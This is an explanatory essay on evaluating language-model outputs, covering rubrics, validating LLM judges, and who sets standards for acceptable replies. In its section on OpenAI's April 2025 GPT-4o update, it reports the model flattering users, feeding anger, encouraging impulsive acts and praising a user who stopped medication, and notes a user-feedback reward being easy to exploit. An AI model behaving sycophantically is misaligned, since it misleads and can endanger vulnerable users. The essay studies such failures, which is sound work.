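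A criterion that every reply passes is still useful to a product team. If every reply from both the old and new prompts includes an apology, checking for one can't help the lead choose between the prompts. But the team should keep the criterion in its test suite, because replies might no longer include an apology after next month's model update.

### Rubric scores against lawyers' preferences

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing rubric scores with experts' overall verdicts. In the study, 51 practising lawyers judged model-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. The researchers had told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions for each task. On some tasks a lawyer scored all three versions with an expert-written rubric, and on others the lawyer compared them in pairs.

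| | Rubric | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

On single comparisons, the rubrics barely did better than a coin toss, which would put the higher-quality version ahead half the time. The correlation looks far better for preferences because it pools many lawyers' judgements on each task, which averages out individual errors. One reason the rubrics did poorly is that both versions received the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria. When the points differed, the higher-quality version more often received more.

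The better versions were usually longer, and people may simply favour longer documents. The researchers regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. About 66% of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the better version would win only about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. Removing the whole share would correct too much if careful legal analysis simply takes more words, and the rubric scores had no similar correction.

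The "excellent" label is also open to question. It meant that the prompt had asked for more depth, precision and nuance, so a lawyer who preferred the "good" version might have been right. The rubrics were not written to detect those differences. The study shows only that these rubrics missed a kind of quality that lawyers could partly detect, and a rubric written with depth and nuance in mind might have caught it.

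### Repairing the rubric

Supporters of rubrics can point out that people found all these defects because somebody had written the criteria down. A developer can see that return instructions earn six points and dispute that score, but can't examine a lead's feeling that a reply is wrong in the same way. Yang, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that people can audit a rubric criterion by criterion, whereas a preference doesn't show why one document won. Lawyers' preferences were also not very consistent. A lawyer's choice matched the other lawyers' majority choice for the same task and quality levels only 66.2% of the time.

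Some rubrics are corrected before anyone uses them. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, a second expert checked every criterion, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9%. This kind of check catches bad criteria more easily than missing ones, because the reviewer is judging criteria that are already written. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in experts' rubrics for financial research, and three analysts who didn't know where the rubrics came from each preferred the automatically generated ones. Some of their objections were about how finely a rubric should divide the work, which an institution can decide for itself.

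Other repairs address training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes regularly grading the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge, and watching for a growing gap between their scores. Its dropout method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing them before training begins. Comparing two judges' scores on the same rubric also can't reveal what the rubric omits, which Mahmoud and colleagues discovered only by removing the rubric.

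Repairing a rubric therefore depends partly on the unstated judgement that rubrics are supposed to replace. The shop can use that judgement by having the lead pass or fail each reply before seeing its score. Suppose 80 of 100 replies score at least the threshold of 0.7, but the lead would refuse to send 12 of them and would send 5 of the 20 that fell short. Then 15% of the replies that clear the threshold are unacceptable, however high the average score is. The lead and a developer can decide whether each of the 17 disagreements calls for a new criterion, a condition on an existing one or a different weight, then test the changes on fresh replies.

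A few disagreements may fit none of these repairs, such as the lead's rejection of the reply that was too smooth. The shop can still check such a verdict by showing the reply to two colleagues who haven't heard the lead's opinion. If they also refuse to send it, the shop has good reason to trust the verdict, even without a rule to explain it. If both would send it, the objection may just be the lead's taste.

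## Can a model apply the criteria in place of people?

Three people can settle an argument about one reply, but the shop sends 10,000 a month, and reading them all at a minute each would take about 167 hours. A judge model could read them for about $50, assuming 2,000 tokens per verdict and the price of $2.50 per million input tokens that *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists for GPT-5.4 in April 2026. At that price, the shop can also test every change to its prompt on hundreds of replies. But the verdicts are useful only if they resemble the support lead's, so the team has to check that they do.

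### Setting up a judge

Suppose the judge has to decide whether a reply takes account of what the customer wrote. Its prompt might contain the criterion, the customer's message, the reply and the order record, which might show, for example, that the coat is already back in the warehouse. The prompt would also include a few replies the lead has graded, with the lead's critiques, and an instruction to write a critique before giving a verdict.

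Husain set up Honeycomb's judge similarly. The prompt explained the query language, gave guidelines and showed example queries with Phillip Carter's critiques and verdicts. The next step in Husain's procedure is to compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revise the prompt until the two agree well enough. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends waiting until the human experts agree with one another, then giving the judge the exact rubric they used and setting its temperature to 0.

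A written critique makes a verdict easier to check, but the two don't always match, and a team that stores only the scores can't detect the mismatch. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often contradicted its score on one benchmark, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem.

Replies used as examples in the judge's prompt can't also test the judge, because the prompt includes their verdicts. Replies used to revise the prompt are also unsuitable for testing, because the prompt may overfit them. Husain's instructions, as copied on the site SkillsMP, therefore split the labelled replies three ways. About 15% supply examples for the prompt, about 45% guide revisions, and the rest are held back for a single test at the end. They call for 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures across the two larger sets, even if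 failures are much rarer in practice.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the lead passes 80 of 100 test replies. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with the lead 80% of the time, yet it catches no bad reply. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *pₒ* with the agreement *pₑ* that would occur by chance if both graders kept their overall pass rates:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

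For this judge, pₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Another judge might give these verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lead passes (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Lead fails (20) | 6 | 14 |

This judge agrees with the lead on 86 replies, only six more than the judge that passes everything. Kappa shows the difference between them much better because it corrects for chance agreement. For this judge, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.668, so kappa is about 0.58, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

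Kappa still combines misses with false alarms, so the team should also report the judge's accuracy on good and bad replies separately. This judge correctly labels 72 of 80 good replies, or 90% (its *sensitivity*), and 14 of 20 bad ones, or 70% (its *specificity*, the same measure as EvalGen's coverage). With only 20 bad replies, the 70% is imprecise, and its Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Husain asks for extra failures for this reason.

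### Correcting the pass rate

A team that knows the two hit rates can estimate how many replies are really acceptable. Let *θ* be that share, *q₁* the hit rate on good replies and *q₀* the hit rate on bad ones. The judge passes most of the good replies and, by mistake, some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for *θ*:

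θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Statisticians have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. If the shop's judge passes 84% of the replies from a new prompt, the corrected rate is (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.90, or 90%. If it passes 60%, the corrected rate is 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hit rates to show that such a judge overstates quality when fewer than 75% of outputs are good and understates it when more are.

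It also makes improvements look smaller, because a real gain of ten points raises its pass rate by only six. A flawless feature would get a pass rate of only 90%. If the shop required a 90% pass rate before release and forgot the correction, it would block almost everything.

The correction adds uncertainty because the hit rates are estimates. With the 100 labelled replies above and a pass rate of 78%, Lee and colleagues' method gives a range of about 68% to 92%, no matter how many replies the judge reads. The lead's labels alone, with 80 passes in 100, give a narrower range of 71% to 87%. Other methods combine the lead's labels and the judge's verdicts more efficiently, but Lee and colleagues show that these methods can become biased when the new replies differ from the labelled ones.

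The judge saves labour when the shop changes its prompt, provided the old hit rates still apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them across models assumes the judge is equally accurate on each model's outputs. If the new prompt produces more convincing bad replies and the judge now catches only half of them, a pass rate of 84% means that 85% of replies are acceptable, rather than the 90% estimated from the old rates.

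*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a human-labelled set. The study then used those rates to correct estimates for 65,704 pairs.

Narrowing the range takes many labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where almost none of the outputs are good, about 200 labels bring the width below ten points. The shop's judge needs about 560 if half are for good replies and half for bad ones. Lee and colleagues also propose labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever type adds most to the uncertainty. For the shop's judge, that means about 470 labels, with 340 for good replies and 130 for bad ones.

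### Judges that pass too much

Some judges are much worse than this one at recognising bad outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. At rates of 96% and 25%, a judge would pass 85.5% of outputs from a feature that is right half the time, and 93.9% from one that is right 90% of the time.

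The correction can't fully make up for such a judge's errors. The formula's denominator is only 0.21, so a two-point error in the pass rate changes the corrected figure by nearly ten points. For a judge that passes everything, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

Judges can also score too generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models to score replies one at a time, without a reference answer or another reply for comparison. The replies came in pairs, one preferred and one rejected. On a 1-to-10 scale, some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected replies an average score between 7 and 8. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. The researchers suggest that most replies seem good when a judge sees them in isolation.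 GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so these figures don't show how well the judges match people.

Girrbach and colleagues reduced the ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A judge that gives an 8 a probability of 0.6 and a 9 a probability of 0.4 returns 8.4 instead of a whole number. This and a similar method raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points, but both work only if the team can see the model's probabilities.

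Leniency varies between judges. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared the verdicts of four models with human labels on whether answers respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed as many as 20 violations for every answer it wrongly flagged. The ratio fell to about five to one when the prompt included labelled examples, so examples can change how strict a judge is.

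### Defects that never reached the release gate

A judge can notice a problem without anyone acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the automatic release gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

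The paper's own data suggest that these problems came mostly from the system around the judge, although the paper describes them as the judge's blind spots. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned confirming an order or the contents of the basket. The rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored the rubric scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion.

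A better judge model would not have fixed this gate. A team can test for the same fault by sending a few known bad replies through the whole system and checking that it blocks them. The researchers conclude that automatic judging can guard against regressions but can't replace human review.

### Different verdicts on the same reply

A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply when run more than once. Girrbach and colleagues scored each reply ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and others did so 40–50% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work, including Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

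In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

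The problem is probably smaller in everyday use than these results suggest. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and half of the tasks had a disagreement rate of about 5% or less. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Both judges are small, older models.

A model judge's average scores are steadier than its single verdicts. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers repeated GPT-4o mini's judgements ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The shop could therefore rely on a model judge more for detecting a large fall in quality than for deciding whether to hold back a single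 reply.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its verdicts 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3%, but Qwen's scores agreed better with people's. Norman and colleagues found a clearer case in Qwen 3 8B, which was almost perfectly consistent (0.992 out of 1) but favoured one position about 69% of the time when they showed it each pair in both orders. A team that compares two prompts should also test each pair in both orders, and treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

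### What newer models improve

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. All ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off where possible. The table shows kappa on MT-Bench, where people said which of two answers they preferred, and on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct.

| Judge | Release | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
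| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

In nearly two years, OpenAI's models became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting people's preferences on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that people's preferences differ, which limits how well any judge can match them. Stronger models have appeared since, and reasoning might raise these scores. Still, the pattern suggests that a shop can expect a newer judge to improve most on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a reply contradicts the order record.

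The raw figures on MT-Bench look far better. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, although its kappa was 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would turn 84.9% into a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably explain most of the rest, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie and kappa presumably includes them.

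A model that judges well on one benchmark may not judge well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but was near the bottom on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. A product team also needs to test the judge on its own product's replies, because neither benchmark covers product-specific details such as a refund policy.

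### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All these hit rates are calculated by taking a person's label as the correct answer. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreement. But HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases even with written criteria. If six of ten colleagues would send a reply and four wouldn't, no judge can agree with more than six of them.

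*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem that can arise even when people see a reply in the same way. A rating is *indeterminate* if more than one answer to the grading question is reasonable. Most grading tasks still allow only one answer, a format known as *forced choice*. Graders could instead select every answer they consider reasonable, and the paper calls this selection a *response set*.

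Suppose the shop wants to hold back any reply that a customer could reasonably find cold. Of 100 replies, 10 are plainly cold, 60 plainly aren't, and 30 could be read either way. When the support team has to answer yes or no, it answers no for those 30 because they may not be cold. Judge A classifies every reply into the same three groups as the team but answers yes for the 30. Judge B classifies all 30 as not cold and also misses eight of the 10 that plainly are.

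| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when everyone must pick one answer | 70% | 92% |
| Agreement on which replies could reasonably seem cold | 100% | 62% |

The usual test would select judge B, which lets through 38 of the 40 replies the shop wanted to hold back.

Collecting more forced-choice labels would not reveal the mistake. Let *a* be the share of people who think only "yes" is reasonable, *b* the share who think both answers are, and *f* the chance that someone in the second group picks "yes". Ignoring careless errors, the share of yes answers is

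P(yes) = a + f × b.

Suppose 30% of people answer "yes" when asked whether a reply is cold. Those people may think it clearly is while the rest think it clearly isn't, or everyone may think both answers are reasonable and pick "yes" 30% of the time. A forced choice between "yes" and "no" gives the same result in both cases, but the share of people who consider "yes" reasonable is 30% in the first and 100% in the second.

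Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains the procedure with eight judges. Each judge rated every item ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with instructions to select every reasonable answer. The researchers then picked the judge that scored best on each measure of agreement with people, and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was.

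In the published results, judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an example from the earlier version, judges assessed whether summaries were fluent. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. After answering "not fluent", judges would still have accepted "fluent" as reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

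The 31% is the largest loss, not a typical one, and it depends on assumptions about the human graders. The existing datasets contained only their forced-choice answers, so the researchers simulated the sets of answers they might have selected. When the simulation assumed that graders seldom saw a second reasonable answer, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The models used as judges are also old by now, but a stronger model could still resolve borderline cases differently from the shop's staff.

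Guerdan and colleagues found that rating about 100 items both ways was enough to recover most of the remedy's benefit, even if all the other labels were forced-choice. To compare judges, the team squares the difference between the share of people who selected each answer and the share of the judge's runs that did, then adds up the squares for each item. If 60% of people select "yes" and 80% select "no", while the judge's shares are 50% and 90%, the sum is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The team averages this sum over the items and prefers the judge with the lowest average.

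The researchers say it is even better to tell graders what to do when both answers seem reasonable, or to give them a clearly defined "maybe" option. The shop could write, "Answer yes if a reasonable customer could find the reply cold." People and judge A would then say yes to all 30 borderline replies, and the shop could use the ordinary agreement test to pick the right judge. Telling graders to answer yes only if the reply is plainly cold would make the labels just as consistent, so the shop can't use the agreement test to choose between the two instructions.

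## Who decides what counts as acceptable?

The shop still has to choose one of those two instructions. If the judge flags every reply that a reasonable customer could find cold, colleagues have to rewrite 40 replies in 100. If it flags only the plainly cold ones, they rewrite 10, and some customers get a reply that upsets them. The choice depends on how the shop weighs its staff's time against its customers' feelings, so better measurement won't settle it. Someone may later question whether the person who made the choice had the right to make it.

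Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to when defending a verdict. They call this the verdict's *source of authority* and distinguish it from the mechanism that produces the verdict. "LLM-as-a-judge" names only a mechanism. Suppose a judge model fails the refusal sent on day 35. Its verdict could have the same wording whether or not its prompt contained the shop's rule on late parcels. If the prompt contained the rule, the team can defend the verdict by pointing to it, but if the prompt only asked whether the reply was good, the team can point only to what the model picked up in training.

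### Seven sources of authority

The review distinguishes seven sources. The last column applies each to the refund reply.

| Source | What the verdict rests on | The day-35 reply passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of intended behaviour | It applies the rule that extends the deadline for late parcels |
| Human-elicited criteria | Criteria or a decision that a person supplies for this judgement | The support lead would send it |
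| Model's own knowledge | What the judge model learned in training | It fits the model's idea of good customer service |
| Current implementation | The code and its existing tests | It does what the feature already does |
| Earlier version | How the feature used to behave | It makes the same decision as last month's version |
| Separate implementation | Another system built for the same job | Both systems make the same decision |
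| Implicit signs | Faults that are obvious in nearly any program | It isn't empty and has the right format |

The boundary between the top two rows matters most for the shop. For Mughal and Bilal, a lasting description that others can inspect is a specification, whoever wrote it. So when the lead writes "the customer must have 14 days after the label arrives" and the team keeps the rule, the lead's opinion becomes a specification. This is an improvement, because other people can now examine and dispute the rule. But the rule is only as legitimate as the lead's right to make it, which the classification doesn't cover.

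The review covers 83 studies that use language models to help test ordinary software, so applying it to written replies goes beyond its original scope. Judge models appear in 22 of the studies. The main source of authority was the model's own knowledge in nine of these, a specification in eight and human-elicited criteria in three, so the reasons for trusting an "LLM-as-a-judge" vary widely. Classifying the studies also took some judgement. When the researchers coded 29 of the studies a second time, they changed the main source for four.

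Mughal and Bilal also argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust a verdict. This claim is conceptual, and they did not test it against error rates. They accept that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested second implementation. The shop's original 30-day policy was a good written source, but it did not cover late parcels.

### Three decisions behind one pass mark

The requirement "at least 90% of the replies score 0.7 or more" combines a choice of which qualities matter, a choice of how good is good enough, and an unstated assumption about who bears the consequences of the other 10%. Van der Maden and colleagues separate what a team evaluates from how it measures it and from the level it will accept, and they point out that setting this level involves value judgments. The consequences of poor replies should be considered separately as well, because they can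 completely change which level is right.

Suppose the shop can estimate the probability *p* that a refusal is wrong, and a colleague can check one for £0.50. A wrong refusal costs the shop £2 in follow-up messages and costs the customer a £40 refund. If checking always catches the mistake, it is worth doing when

p × (cost of a wrong refusal) > £0.50.

If the shop counts only its own £2, it should check refusals that have more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If it also counts the customer's £40, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. Both calculations use the same reply and the same estimate. The support lead is probably the best person to judge whether a refusal is wrong, but knowing about refunds doesn't qualify someone to decide how much the shop should care about customers' money.

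### One expert with the final say

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies have one domain expert decide what counts as good. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". A psychologist might do the job for a mental-health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert can take advice but makes the decision, which avoids the paralysis of having too many people involved. Husain and Shankar suspect that a product is trying to do too much if its team seems to need five experts to judge one conversation.

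They object just as firmly to outsourcing the work to a labelling company. Outside graders lack the expert's unspoken knowledge of the product and its users, and the team loses the chance to learn from reading the product's failures. The exceptions are mechanical tasks, such as checking an email address, and hiring outsiders to act as the company's own experts. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate a system that finds medical content.

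This is sensible advice for a team that has spent a month arguing about what "helpful" means. A single standard lets developers make progress, and its faults will be consistent enough for someone to notice. The support lead can also explain a verdict the same afternoon, which a committee usually can't.

But using a single grader hides disagreement without resolving it. The physicians who graded HealthBench's replies disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. If one physician had graded everything, the labels would have shown none of that disagreement. That grader may also have a stake in the answer. A lead who has to keep the queue short may start to favour replies that end conversations, while one who handles the complaints may become generous with refunds.

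The argument against outsourcing can also count against relying on the expert. If the expert's knowledge is too tacit for an outside grader to learn, it is also hard for colleagues to check and hard to replace when the expert leaves.

Husain and Shankar accept that larger organisations, or ones that work across several cultures, may need more than one grader. The graders label the same examples separately, measure their agreement, and discuss which part of the rubric caused each disagreement. They add a rule or an example to cover the disputed case and relabel the affected replies. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records why, so one person still has the final say, but only after the others have stated their objections.

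### The measure people were "rejecting the least"

In larger companies, several groups may each have a reasonable claim to decide what counts as acceptable. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews who worked on legal research listed four such groups. The employer cared most about invented facts, the technical staff wanted to know whether the ranking system and its settings were good, and the vendor and the users each cared about something else. He said that raising a technical score from 80% to 95% might be an achievement, but nobody could tell what it did for the user.

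Another participant, who worked on case-management software, called a meeting to settle what everyone meant by evaluation. The designers, product managers and technical staff had been talking about users' experience, while she and the AI engineers had meant something quite different. The group eventually chose groundedness, here meaning whether the customers' own documents supported the output. The product managers found this measure the easiest to understand, and it was the one "they were rejecting the least".

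That is a weak reason to choose a measure, though perhaps better than it sounds. Everyone in the room could accept groundedness, and a measure that half the company ignores is useless however well it captures quality. Product managers who understand a measure can also argue about its results.

The group agreed only on which quality to measure. When the participant later asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, nobody answered. Agreement may have been easy partly because the measure didn't yet commit anyone to anything. If the group had discussed how low a score would stop a release, some people would probably have started rejecting groundedness again.

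When a refund feature quotes the 30-day policy to refuse a customer whose parcel came late, the refusal is grounded because it matches the policy document. Groundedness doesn't measure whether the policy is fair, so using it as the test of an acceptable reply favours whoever wrote the policy.

Negotiation also favours people who are good at it. The same participant described promoting evaluation as "95% communication" and said that good communicators win in the end. The customer on day 35 can't influence the negotiation, however well she writes, because she isn't at the meeting.

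### When the makers can't see the problem

In van der Maden and colleagues' example of the patronising chatbot, the makers had seen nothing wrong with its tone until a young Black woman tried it. She was arguably a better judge of tone than they were, which is a reason not to dismiss her reaction as one person's taste. People who build a chatbot know what each sentence is meant to do, and they are rarely the ones who find its replies patronising. The makers or a specialist could better judge whether the chatbot's advice is correct. Who should decide therefore depends on the quality in question, and a team that lets one person judge them all will get some of them wrong.

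Adding a few users doesn't guarantee that the team will hear about such a problem. If one customer in ten finds the tone patronising, a random panel of three has a 73% chance (0.9³) of including none of them, and a panel of ten still has a 35% chance. If the panel decides by majority, a lone objector will be outvoted. To catch these problems, a team should recruit people likely to notice them and investigate any objection instead of counting votes.

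Language raises the same issue. hamel.dev recommends that a reviewer who knows both the users' language and their culture set the standard for replies in that language, because a translation can keep a sentence's meaning but lose its tone. If the shop starts selling in Japan, the support lead in Leeds can check the refund amount in a Japanese reply but shouldn't decide whether the apology is adequate.

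Lay users can also add criteria that experts forget, as in the study where they thought of formatting before the dietitians did. But they are poor judges of faults they can't see, so a customer may be delighted with a clear, warm reply that misstates her legal rights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company with millions of users can let their feedback decide what counts as acceptable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it gave users' feedback more weight than its own testers' doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results.

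The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, so that training made well-liked replies more likely. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

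Before release, the evidence looked like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test sets, including ones for behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

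OpenAI considered whether a few testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. So the decision-makers, who are unnamed in the account, overruled the testers who had doubts.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of what users had reported by then. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully".

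In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds OpenAI's mistake easy to understand. The company probably had hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all of them looked strong. Researchers learn over their careers to trust measurements over hunches, and a large number of measurements can seem complete when it isn't. Lambert also suspects that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data produced a reward that was too easy to exploit. He cites the view that sycophancy tends to appear when the person who wrote a message also grades the answer.

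Suppose 90% of the shop's customers who get a refund click thumbs-up, but only 20% of those who are refused do. A prompt that grants 60% of requests would get a thumbs-up from 62% of customers, and one that grants 80% would get 76%. An A/B test on thumbs-up rates would therefore favor the more generous prompt even if every extra refund broke the policy, and the result wouldn't show why that prompt won.

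Users' votes provide information that nobody else has, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a vote records only whether the person liked the reply at the time. Someone may click thumbs-up on a supportive reply, stop taking their medication, and be harmed weeks later.

This case doesn't establish that expert testers should always have the final say. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and much of their concern was about style. Lambert remarks that models often feel odd and that it is hard to say what is off about them. Nobody publishes an apology when testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so one case can't show how often such feelings are right. Lambert also wonders whether the new version might have been the better assistant for most purposes but a bad one for personal reflection. If so, the A/B test measured the average correctly,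 and OpenAI's mistake was to base its decision on that average.

The testers had a stronger case than the word "subjective" suggests. They were experienced designers who knew OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published description of how its models should behave, and the Spec already discouraged sycophancy. If somebody had connected "slightly off" with that rule, the testers' case would have been much harder to dismiss, because it would have set OpenAI's own written standard against a user survey.

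Afterwards, OpenAI made several commitments:

- Problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, can block a release.
- Proxy measurements or testers' impressions can be enough to block one, even when the A/B tests look good.
- Release testing includes sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

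The second commitment changes who can overrule whom, but it doesn't specify how strong or widely shared an impression has to be. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

### The supplier's rules

A team that makes none of these choices still gets a standard, because the supplier's training fills whatever gaps the prompt leaves.

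OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company divides control of the model between itself, developers and users. Hard rules, such as those against helping with serious physical harm, apply whatever a developer or user wants. Defaults apply until somebody changes them. Developers and users can change the model's tone by the way they write, but they must explicitly ask it to depart from defaults such as truthfulness. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's generally take priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. The shop can therefore tell the model to be brief and formal, and a customer can't get it to ignore the refund policy if the model works as intended.

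The defaults contain value judgements. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the reply that breaks the rules starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would prefer the second reply. OpenAI argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and values, so people need written rules to argue about. It doesn't claim that a more intelligent model would discover which reply is right.

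OpenAI's rules have had far more scrutiny than a shop could give its own. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Because the rules are public, outsiders can also tell a fault from an intended behaviour. Lambert says that critics of GPT-4o could hold OpenAI to its rule against sycophancy because OpenAI had written it down.

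The Spec is far too general to serve as a standard for refund replies, though. It describes the model, leaves the rest of the product to others, and can't contain a rule for late parcels. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow it, partly because the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. When a customer loses £40, the shop has to answer the complaint, not the supplier. The model's default is a reasonable starting point for a shop that has no opinion about greetings, but it is a poor defence of a refund decision.

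### Asking the public

When a supplier's defaults affect a billion people, it is odd for the supplier's staff alone to choose them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to involve others. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, read prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria. They did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had described earlier pilot studies of about the same size with a previous version of the Spec. Participants in those pilots reviewed proposed rules as well as behaviour.

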